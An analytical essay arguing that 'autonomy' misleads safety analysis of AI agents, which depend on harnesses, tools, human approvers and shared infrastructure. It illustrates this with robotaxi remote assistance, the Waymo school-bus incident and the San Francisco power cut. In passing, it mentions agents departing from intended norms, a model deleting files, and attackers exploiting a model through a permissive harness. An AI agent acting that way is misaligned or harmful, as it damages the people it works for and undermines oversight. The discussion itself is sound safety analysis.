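# How the word "autonomy" misleads safety analysis of AI agents

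## What "autonomous" means and what an AI agent depends on

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions through tools. It might search a website, edit a file or send a message, then read the result and choose its next action, often for many rounds. Companies now sell agents that write software, file expenses and answer customers. People commonly call these agents autonomous, a word they also use for driverless taxis and some weapons. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "govern", and *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) traces it to the self-rule of city-states. Engineers used it more modestly, for machines a step beyond conveyor belts and assembly robots, whose designers fix every goal and every means in advance. But the word still suggests independence. This matters for safety because people who think an agent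 is independent will tend to look only at the model for the causes of its failures and for the remedies.

### What it takes to book a flight

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a seat from Lisbon to Oslo on Thursday, under 250 euros, and goes off to make lunch.

| Step | What the agent needs | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | A model, and a data centre to run it | The model's developer, a cloud company |
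| Turn the model's output into actions | A harness: software that runs the model in a loop, passes it information and carries out its tool calls | The maker of the product |
| Find flights | A search tool and a network connection | A travel site, a telecoms company |
| Reserve the seat | Permission to log in and to use passport details | The traveller |
| Pay | A payment service and permission to spend | A bank, the traveller |
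| Get past a fraud check | A person to approve the charge | The traveller, whose phone is in the other room |
| Recover when the fare vanishes halfway through | A person with authority to repair the booking | The airline's help desk |

The model reads the request and picks the flight. Nearly everything else comes from other parties. These include tool providers, who supply the services and programs that the agent calls, and the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to use. Here the deployer is the traveller, but at work it might be the traveller's employer. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in software terms: a coordinating wrapper, a language model from one provider, and tools that run as independent services. It uses "agent" for the wrapper and counts the model as one of the wrapper's suppliers,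 whereas people usually mean the model, so there is already some disagreement about which part is supposed to be autonomous.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. Its example is a stack of receipts from a business trip. The model plans the steps, reads each photo and works out the category. The harness may contain an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Without access to the expense software, a tool, the model can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment settles which files and systems lie within reach, so that the same agent poses different risks on a company laptop and on a private phone. (Anthropic uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails. *Risks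 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for the software that provides the control loop and executes the tools. The broader usage takes in the narrower one, since the instructions reach the model through that software.)

Anthropic observes that most policy discussion centres on the model, though an agent's behaviour depends on all four layers, and an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. As a company that sells models, Anthropic has some interest in spreading responsibility to its customers' configurations, but its point is easy to check. If the booking agent loses its permission to spend, the same model with the same request can no longer buy anything.

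People are another layer that an agent depends on. In Anthropic's account, they stand outside the agent and set each action to "always allow," "needs approval," or "block." The agent needs their answers, just as it needs the other layers, and may not always get them. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, which is why its coding product can show a whole plan for review in advance. Other people are the fallback, expected to step in when the agent errs or cannot proceed. The airline's help desk staff have this role even if nobody has told them.

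The other layer is the shared infrastructure of power, networks, cloud services and models that many agents depend on at once. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A firm that keeps a backup agent from a different vendor may therefore be using the same model for both, and if that model fails, both agents fail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing. Inspecting either agent by itself will not reveal the risk.

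### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

We can't yet say whether the booking agent is autonomous, because the word has at least two meanings and the agent fits only one of them well. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two of them. The first is self-sufficiency, the capability to take care of oneself. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region" of a country. Neither implies the other, since an autonomous region may, for example, import all its food.

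Bradshaw and colleagues give the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do a good deal by themselves, but failure would have been so expensive that NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. The reverse error, over-trust, gives a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant. A booking agent with a stored credit card, no spending limit and no approval step is arguably an example. Nobody controls its choices while it runs, but it halts when the travel site goes down, and may buy a fare without luggage for someone who is moving house.

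That last example shows that self-sufficiency has two parts. Bradshaw and colleagues mostly mean competence, which is whether the machine can cope with the situation unaided. An agent also needs supplies, such as electricity, a network and a working payment service, and more competence does not provide them. A better model might notice the missing luggage, but it would still stop in a power cut. For AI agents, the useful sense of self-sufficiency is being able to keep working without outside help or supplies.

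Even specialists confuse the two meanings. Bradshaw and colleagues discuss a proposal by Michael Luck and others that a machine is autonomous when it generates its own goals, and they classify it under self-sufficiency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which adopts the same two terms, cites the same group's work but classifies generating one's own goals under self-directedness. The second classification seems better, since a system can set its own goals and still be unable to run without a server. If specialists disagree about this, people writing press releases will probably confuse the meanings too.

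### The myths that concern dependence

The 2013 essay was a response to a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The first of the essay's seven myths is that autonomy is a single thing, and the second is that numbered levels of autonomy are useful. Three of the others are directly about dependence.

One misconception is that autonomy is a "widget", a component that a manufacturer can build in and a buyer can order. The task force had also objected to this idea, and preferred to describe a capability of the larger system that arises when human and machine abilities are integrated. For Bradshaw and colleagues, autonomy is an idealised description of how machine, work and situation interact. On this view, a developer cannot ship an autonomous model, only one that will run without supervision in some harness, on some tasks, with some people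 nearby.

Self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation, so it is a myth that "autonomous" systems are autonomous without qualification. No machine or person performs competently in every situation, but almost any machine can look autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A thermostat works unattended in a living room but fails outdoors in Antarctica, although nothing inside it has changed. A claim that an agent "works without supervision" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where, on what tasks, and with which services running. Designers who leave that out may see a system perform well for months and then fail when its surroundings change.

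The third myth is that full autonomy would make collaboration with people unnecessary. Bradshaw and colleagues grant that some systems need to run without people, such as NASA's Remote Agent software for distant spacecraft, where signals from Earth would arrive too late to help. But they note that the most demanding deployments of their day, including military drones, underwater vehicles and disaster robots, all had human experts in crucial roles. A related myth is that machines simply replace human workers. A household robot that does a chore "on its own" leaves its owner with the different job of setting the goal, watching progress and intervening.

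This argumentative essay predicted that machine agents would stay limited in generality for the foreseeable future, and that premise has aged. Staufer and colleagues' index includes only agents that can handle loose instructions and adapt to new tasks, and it still describes thirty. Greater generality weakens the argument that people must always provide the missing judgment. It doesn't weaken the argument that agents depend on outside supplies, because an agent that can plan an entire holiday needs more outside services than one that can only look up a fare.

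### One agent, several verdicts

Most recent definitions treat autonomy as self-directedness, but they measure it against different things. Suppose the booking agent now runs overnight for a travel company, buying hundreds of tickets with no approval step. It scores high under *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which defines autonomy as "self-action", the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. It also scores high under *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. That paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on intentions. An agent that has many tools but often consults its user has more agency and less autonomy than one that has only a calculator but never consults its user.

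Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, would say that the overnight buyer is not autonomous. The theory classifies agents by mandate, an authorisation that defines what an agent may do on behalf of a principal, who can revoke it. An agent is delegated if a principal holds such a mandate, however long the agent runs unwatched, and autonomous only if no principal retains authority over it. For example, a coding agent working for a developer is delegated, and a program that plays games against itself is autonomous. Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership, which covers who keeps the agent running and who can shut it down. Even an autonomous agent has an owner, so the absence of a principal implies nothing about whether the agent is self-sufficient.

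The travel company's agent has thus gone from highly autonomous to not autonomous only because the definition changed. Each definition is reasonable for its purpose. Ferreira's concerns who must answer for the agent, while the other two concern how often a person checks on it. Problems arise when a finding about accountability is mistaken for one about oversight, or the reverse, because both are described as findings about autonomy. For example, an agent's principal can have full formal authority to revoke its mandate but be asleep while it acts.

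How long an agent works before it stops or a person interrupts it may depend on more than the agent itself. When Anthropic tracked the longest such stretches in its coding tool, they lengthened smoothly across model releases. This suggested to the company that users' growing trust and changes to the product contributed to the increase, along with the model's abilities.

### Autonomy as something people ascribe

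Some work in sociology and anthropology goes further and denies that autonomy is a property of the machine. Weber and Suchman (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, developed this idea in an argument against automated weapons, and aimed to widen the analysis from the weapon to the practices around it. In a briefing for a United Nations meeting the same year, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) described autonomy as a capacity that particular configurations of people and technologies make possible. She would ask whether a configuration leaves human beings able to take responsibility. Suchman and Thimm (2024), in the interview *There is no such thing as a machine that acts …*, make the most general claim, that every machine's actions depend on its ties to people. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*,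 use "co-agency" to describe people and machines jointly producing responsible action. Views of this kind are known as distributed agency. They attribute an action to a whole system of people, software and organisations, not to any one part of it.

Self-driving cars supply the most concrete evidence. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on more than 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others between 2019 and 2021. Tennant and Stilgoe looked for "attachments", the relationships with people, objects, institutions and infrastructure that a technology needs and that its publicity tends to omit. Developers readily listed them in private. The cars relied on detailed maps, and one interviewee described a team of 100 people in India who labelled the sensor data used for the maps. Software that had learned from white lines could fail where the lines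 were hidden. One developer said that the vehicle itself only records data, and that the learning happens in a central system for the whole fleet. Tennant and Stilgoe prefer the word "heteronomous", meaning dependent on others and governed by them. They also cite a count of 168 people needed to keep one "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

They also find that talk of autonomy mixes three promises: freedom for the traveller, a car that drives itself, and a technology that advances on its own and that regulators should leave alone. These promises can conflict. For example, someone who no longer has to drive may come to depend on a technology company to get anywhere.

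Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, extend the argument to AI agents and make it more radical. They argue that agency is something one party attributes to another, and that it makes no sense to say a model has "more" of it. They review six influential definitions from AI research between 1993 and 1997. Five treat agency as the property of an individual and leave out accountability. The exception came from Cristiano Castelfranchi, who called autonomy "an intrinsically social notion". For an alternative, they turn to the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to bring about behaviour, direct it towards an end and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns whether others praise or blame the behaviour, and which rights and duties they recognise. An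 agent can have one without the other. The booking agent has a fair amount of flexibility, but when it buys the wrong ticket, the bank charges the traveller, the traveller complains to the company, and no one holds the agent accountable.

Timaite and Castelle conclude that ascribing agency to an AI system can shift blame, which is their most important claim for safety. If people accept that the agent acted, they hold the firm that built or deployed it a little less responsible. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do, and they think legal personhood for AI agents would enable this.

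That warning does not depend on the rest of the theory. A model might have real, measurable dispositions, and a company could still exaggerate them to escape a lawsuit. Attributing an action to the whole system can also help people avoid blame, because the model's developer can point to the deployer, the deployer to the tool provider, and each of them to the user who clicked "allow". Timaite and Castelle recognize this difficulty, which ethicists call the problem of many hands, and propose that regulators license accountability explicitly. Anyone who attributes an action to a whole system still has to specify who should have done what.

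### The objection from universal dependence

People depend on things too. A surgeon relies on nurses, a blood bank and the hospital's electricity, but still decides where to cut. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a Navy SEAL, though seen as a model of autonomy, relies on his team, which relies on the wider Navy. The Defense Science Board remarked that there are no fully autonomous soldiers or sailors. Tennant and Stilgoe grant that human drivers need carmakers, road builders and fuel refiners. If dependence ruled out autonomy, nothing would be autonomous, and it would be odd to single out AI agents for being dependent.

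The positive half of the objection is stronger. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) holds that an agent can depend on external input and still be autonomous, provided it remains the primary locus of decision-making. The paper contrasts this with a trading algorithm, which operates at scale but rigidly executes a strategy that a firm wrote beforehand, so the decisions belong to the firm. An agent that works out its own strategy is different, and the paper expects agents with more autonomy to find novel strategies, form coalitions and depart from intended norms. A simple experiment can isolate the model's contribution by swapping one model for another while keeping the harness, tools, permissions and network the same. If the first model deletes files that the second leaves alone, their shared dependence on the same servers and electricity does not explain the difference, so pointing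 to that dependence does not address the safety concern.

This argument succeeds in showing that a system can be self-directed without being self-sufficient, and the relational writers do not really avoid it. Suchman defines autonomy as self-directed action and draws a sharp line at the point where a weapon selects and engages targets with no built-in requirement for human control. Drawing that line depends on facts about what the machine does and what people no longer do.

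But outside supplies don't all affect a decision in the same way. A power company can stop the booking agent but has no influence over which flight it picks. A search tool that returns yesterday's prices changes the choice, even though nobody meant to control it. The traveller who must approve the payment can veto the choice if they notice the request. Similarly, if a clerk mislabels the scan and the surgeon removes the healthy kidney, the surgeon did decide where to cut, but an inquiry that stopped there would leave the labelling as it was for the next patient. We can credit an agent with its own decisions and still ask who shaped them and who could have stopped them.

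An agent can therefore choose its own actions and still depend on people and services, and the mistakes come from inferring too much from either fact. Someone who sees an agent choose its own actions may conclude that it can manage alone, and so dismiss the support staff and never ask what happens when the network fails. Someone who sees how many people and services an agent depends on may conclude that these people control it, although the data centre's operator has no idea that the agent is buying a ticket to Oslo. In cases such as a stalled robotaxi, a deleted database or a security test that reached real companies, the question is which safety conclusions were wrong because somebody mistook the agent's self-directedness for self-sufficiency, or its dependence for being under control.

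## Robotaxis and the people who advise them

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had about 3,000 of them in six American cities in early 2026. The cars choose their speed, their lane and when to turn, which makes them more self-directed than most machines called autonomous. They also send questions to people in offices that may be overseas. These people answer the questions or suggest actions but don't steer the car, an arrangement the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares it to phoning a friend. That makes the help sound optional, but whether it is depends on what the car asks and what it does with the answer.

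### How a car asks for help

Most of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in early 2026. The companies disagree about what their remote staff's job resembles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's letter, written by a former Navy jet pilot, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents do not watch any particular car.

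According to Waymo, its driving software sends a request for human advice when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. A request therefore doesn't always mean that the car is stuck. In an example from Motional, another robotaxi company, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops, and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The subjects of requests also change as the software improves. In 2022 about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but better lane changing has since cut that share to about 6 per cent.

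Waymo's system then passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent sees some version of the car's sensor data. At Zoox, which Amazon owns, staff get the car's visual and audio data, along with its planned next move. Motional's staff get data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. Waymo's letter lists the agents' tasks, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, but does not describe the agent's screen.

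The agent can usually answer a question, approve the car's plan or propose another path. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. The software can also reject an answer. In one case Waymo cites, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Aurora's trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do it, and they pull off the road if nobody answers.

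Tesla lets its staff do more, including nudging a car forwards or backwards, changing its destination and rebooting its systems. As a last resort they can take over the driving, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. This is remote driving, though Tesla classifies it as remote assistance. Waymo has a more limited tool, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph and fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

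### What the companies disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on 17 February, the date of the company's letter to Markey, reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for the 3,000 vehicles. Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, not including the time the agent takes to think. A team based only in the United States handles collisions, contact with police and other emergencies.

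Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox with 14 questions about their remote operators. He asked where the operators worked, what licences they held, how long messages took, and how the companies kept out hackers and drunk operators. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to answer his question about how often people intervened.

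May Mobility objected that companies measure these sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial to how well its software performs. This objection has some merit, since a car that often asks for confirmation may simply be more cautious than one that never asks. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would have addressed Waymo's objection, and the companies withheld it too, with Waymo calling such data a trade secret.

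The companies' answers about delay varied. May Mobility gave a range of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Nuro gave 200. Motional's messages took 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. Zoox reported a worst case of 333, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office treats the variation as a danger in itself and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. It concedes that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. A quarter-second delay does little harm when a stationary car is waiting for an answer, but it could cause a crash when a person is steering from another city. Tesla's missing figure therefore matters most, because its staff can steer.

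Markey's report also objects that Waymo alone uses agents overseas, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. It argues that if cars pull over when they lose contact with their agents, they must depend on them. Waymo would answer that pulling over safely is exactly what an independent car should do. These positions involve different kinds of self-sufficiency, since a car that can always stop safely by itself doesn't need an agent to avoid a crash but may need one to finish the trip.

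### What one agent for 43 cars shows

With 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, there are roughly 43 cars per agent. Even if every agent were busy with a different car, they could attend to only about 2 per cent of the fleet at once, which is good evidence against the suspicion that somebody in an office is secretly driving. The certification company TÜV SÜD also audited whether Waymo's practice was remote assistance or remote driving and, according to Waymo, found that it followed the industry's guidelines for assistance.

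The ratio is much less informative about how often the cars get help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars give about 400,000 rides in that time, which leaves about 106 seconds of agent time per ride. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If each took ten seconds, the agents could in principle answer ten questions on every ride, so the published figures are consistent with cars that need help every few minutes as well as cars that rarely need it.

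The average also doesn't show busy moments, when many cars may send requests at once because they have all met the same problem, as happened in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. The ratio can also change as the fleet grows. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the fleet had nearly 3,800 vehicles by April 2026, which would mean 54 cars per agent if Waymo had hired no more agents.

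The ratio also leaves out some of the people who help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a robotaxi after a shooting. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in, then nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes. It still took up an officer's time at the scene of a shooting, and Waymo's staffing figures won't include that officer.

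Finally, counting interventions doesn't measure how much each one matters. An agent's answer counts once whether it confirms that a back seat is clean or tells a car that it may move.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary facts about the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both its stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

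An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by on the Waymo's side of the road. Then a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, counting the Waymo, and none hit anyone.

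Waymo's phrase "advice, not control" accurately describes the steering. Nobody in Novi touched the wheel or the accelerator, and the software made the final decision to go. But the car had already, and correctly, stopped, and it set off again after a person answered its query. Advice works much like permission when a car is stopped until it receives an answer about whether to proceed.

The car's ability to reject advice protects better against collisions than against wrong answers to the car's own questions. A car can check a proposed path against its sensors and wait if someone is riding into it, as with the cyclist. In Austin, the car asked about the lights and stop arms because its software was unsure of them. To reject the answer, the software would have needed enough confidence in its own reading of them, and with that confidence it would not have needed to ask.

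Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and that seems fair. It also asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but those explanations look weaker. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't account for the error. The bus had its signals on before the question and still had its arms out after the answer, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds would not have mattered. The agent may have had a poor view, misread a good one or pressed the wrong button. The agent was also asked two things at once, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could be an answer to either. The NTSB has not said which explanation is right, or what the agent saw.

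The other five vehicles make it harder to say how the Waymo compares with human drivers. Unlike them, it stopped at first, but then it passed the bus too. In December 2025, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for some 30 years, gives what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered, which a single incident can't provide.

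### The software fault and the human answer

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, and at least some of those incidents had a different cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes a fault in the driving software. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

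The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It filed the recall in December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault but no collisions.

The recall report does not mention remote agents, and the fault it describes can occur without one, because the car itself misjudges the bus. On 12 January, the car stopped, requested help from a remote agent and got a wrong answer. Fixing the fault in the recall report would not have prevented the agent's error, and a better answer from Novi would not have helped a car that never requested one. The January incident may still involve a software problem, since the car needed help to recognise flashing lights on a clear morning. But not every passed bus shows that the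 November update failed, and the agent's error does not explain all the other incidents.

Axios reported that Austin's school district told the regulator that five more incidents had occurred in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software. In November 2026, the regulator began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The query will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

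The regulator's query doesn't establish that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Most of the counted incidents came after the update, but that period is also much longer than the one before it. Without the total or the number of buses the cars met, we can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. The public facts also don't show how many of the later incidents began with a question to an agent. If many did, another change to the prediction software will not be enough.

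### Following the chain of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that can deal with both kinds of failure. It treats accidents as failures of control. A system can be dangerous even when no part has broken, because the parts may act on wrong information or give each other unsuitable instructions.

An STPA analyst begins with the harm to prevent and the situation that could lead to it. Here the harm is an injured child, and the hazard is a car that moves past a bus while children are getting on or off. The analyst then draws the control structure. A controller is any person, program or organisation that directs part of the process. It issues control actions, such as "stop" or "proceed", and receives feedback about what is happening. It also has a picture of the situation, which Leveson calls a process model. If that picture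 is wrong, even a sensible controller can give a dangerous instruction.

The analyst next asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways: a controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it creates a hazard, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last step is to look for causes, such as missing feedback or a mistaken understanding of the situation. Engineers usually do this analysis before an accident, and Leveson has a related method for use afterwards. The first method still makes sense for Waymo because its cars continue to drive past schools, where something else could go wrong.

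Here is the control structure for 12 January, as far as the public facts allow.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives | Unsafe or doubtful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | Lights and stop arms | A view of the traffic | None known |
| Driving software | Stopping, asking, moving off | Sensors and the agent's answer | Ended its stop too soon |
| Remote agent | The answer to the car's question | Information from the car; the NTSB has not published the details | Said "No" while the signals were active |
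| Waymo's managers | Software, wording of questions, training, hours of service | Logs, citations, complaints from schools | Kept cars running at school pick-up times after earlier violations |
| Federal regulator | Recalls and investigations | Company filings and reports from schools | Had not secured a halt at those times |

The bottom two rows need some defence, since neither Waymo's managers nor the regulator was on East Oltorf Street. On 24 November 2025, the regulator emailed Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating at common pick-up and drop-off times. The regulator asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. According to Koopman, Waymo refused the district's request. Seven weeks after the email, a Waymo was facing a bus at 7:55 on a school morning. Both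 organisations knew enough by then to consider a halt, though it would have had drawbacks for passengers, and reasonable people might have judged them too great.

An analyst who looked only at the model would recommend better recognition of buses. That would help, and Waymo should do it, but the next time the software had low confidence, a mistaken "No" could still let the car proceed. An analyst who looked only at the operator would retrain the agent, the person whom people find easiest to blame. Waymo says in its letter that it already does this: an agent who makes a mistake instantly loses certification and must complete remedial training before returning to work. But the next agent may then get the same question and the same view.

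Waymo could change how the links in the chain of control work together. The simplest change would be to give the agent's two possible answers different weight. A wrong "Yes, the signals are active" delays the car a little, while a wrong "No" may put a child in front of a moving car. So Waymo could let a single agent tell a car to stay where it is but require more before releasing it, such as a second agent's agreement or a clear view of the folded stop arms. The company could also split the question in two, so that an agent who thinks the vehicle is not a school bus has to say so separately. These changes would leave some cars standing in traffic unnecessarily. The fault behind the December recall came from a feature meant to stop cars from getting in the way, so the designers would have to decide how much obstruction they will accept for safety around children.

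Under Waymo's system, an agent who has given advice goes back to the pool once the car proceeds, and may never see the result. Another change would be to keep the agent connected until the car has passed the bus, so that person has a chance to notice the stop arms and correct the answer. With 70 people on duty, doing this for every request would take up a lot of staff time, but it might be practical for requests that may involve a school bus.

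Other remedies use information from outside the car. Koopman suggests using online services that track school buses so that cars can avoid them, or putting safety drivers in the vehicles. He also credits the cameras on Austin's buses for much of what is known about the violations there. In Atlanta, the reports depended on someone happening to see a violation. Bus cameras don't stop a robotaxi, but they give the school district and the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the company under investigation.

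Waymo can also take cars off certain roads while it looks for the cause of a problem. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, its safety committee restricted freeway driving, which the company began to resume on 25 June, according to a recall report filed with NHTSA. Waymo could also restrict driving during school hours. Such restrictions are useful because they can start before anyone knows whether the software or the agent was at fault.

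STPA is a limited guide to what should be fixed first, because it identifies ways control can fail without estimating how often each will happen. An analyst who looks long enough can find something for everyone to fix. Waymo can fairly reply that, by its own count over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that figure is right, keeping the cars off the road for long periods could make travel less safe overall. The figure is a weaker argument against rewording a question or asking a second agent, since neither takes a car out of service.

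Each remedy also needs someone to carry it out. Koopman notes that the NTSB typically addresses each recommendation to a particular party, so one incident might produce separate advice for a manufacturer, a fleet operator and a regulator. The board then tracks their replies but cannot make them comply. Koopman lists several recommendations on automated vehicles, going back to 2015, for which the board rated the response from the federal regulator or its parent department unacceptable.

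## Shared infrastructure: the San Francisco power cut and cloud outages

In Austin, a car sent a question to one person and received a wrong answer. When hundreds of cars send questions at once, the answers may also be delayed. This happened in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, which Fortune reported was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights across the area went dark, and Waymo's cars there all began sending questions about the same unusual situation to the same small group of people.

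### The evening of 20 December

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and says it is now adapting them to its current scale.

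Two later filings with California's utilities regulator give more detail. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also speaks for the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
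| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual volume |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the same car |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

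Waymo counted 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that fell under the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the figure is for stops, and many cars stopped more than once. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining 64 or so, somebody had to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks did this 62 times and first responders twice, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

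Waymo points out that some of the stops came from ordinary traffic or other people's driving rather than from dark signals. The count also gives a two-minute stop the same weight as an hour-long one, and Waymo has not disclosed how long each stop lasted.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another incident held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. SFMTA concedes that the records can't cleanly separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, and that most of the day's extra emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. It also thinks staff underreported incidents because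 they had more urgent work.

### Too many questions or no connection

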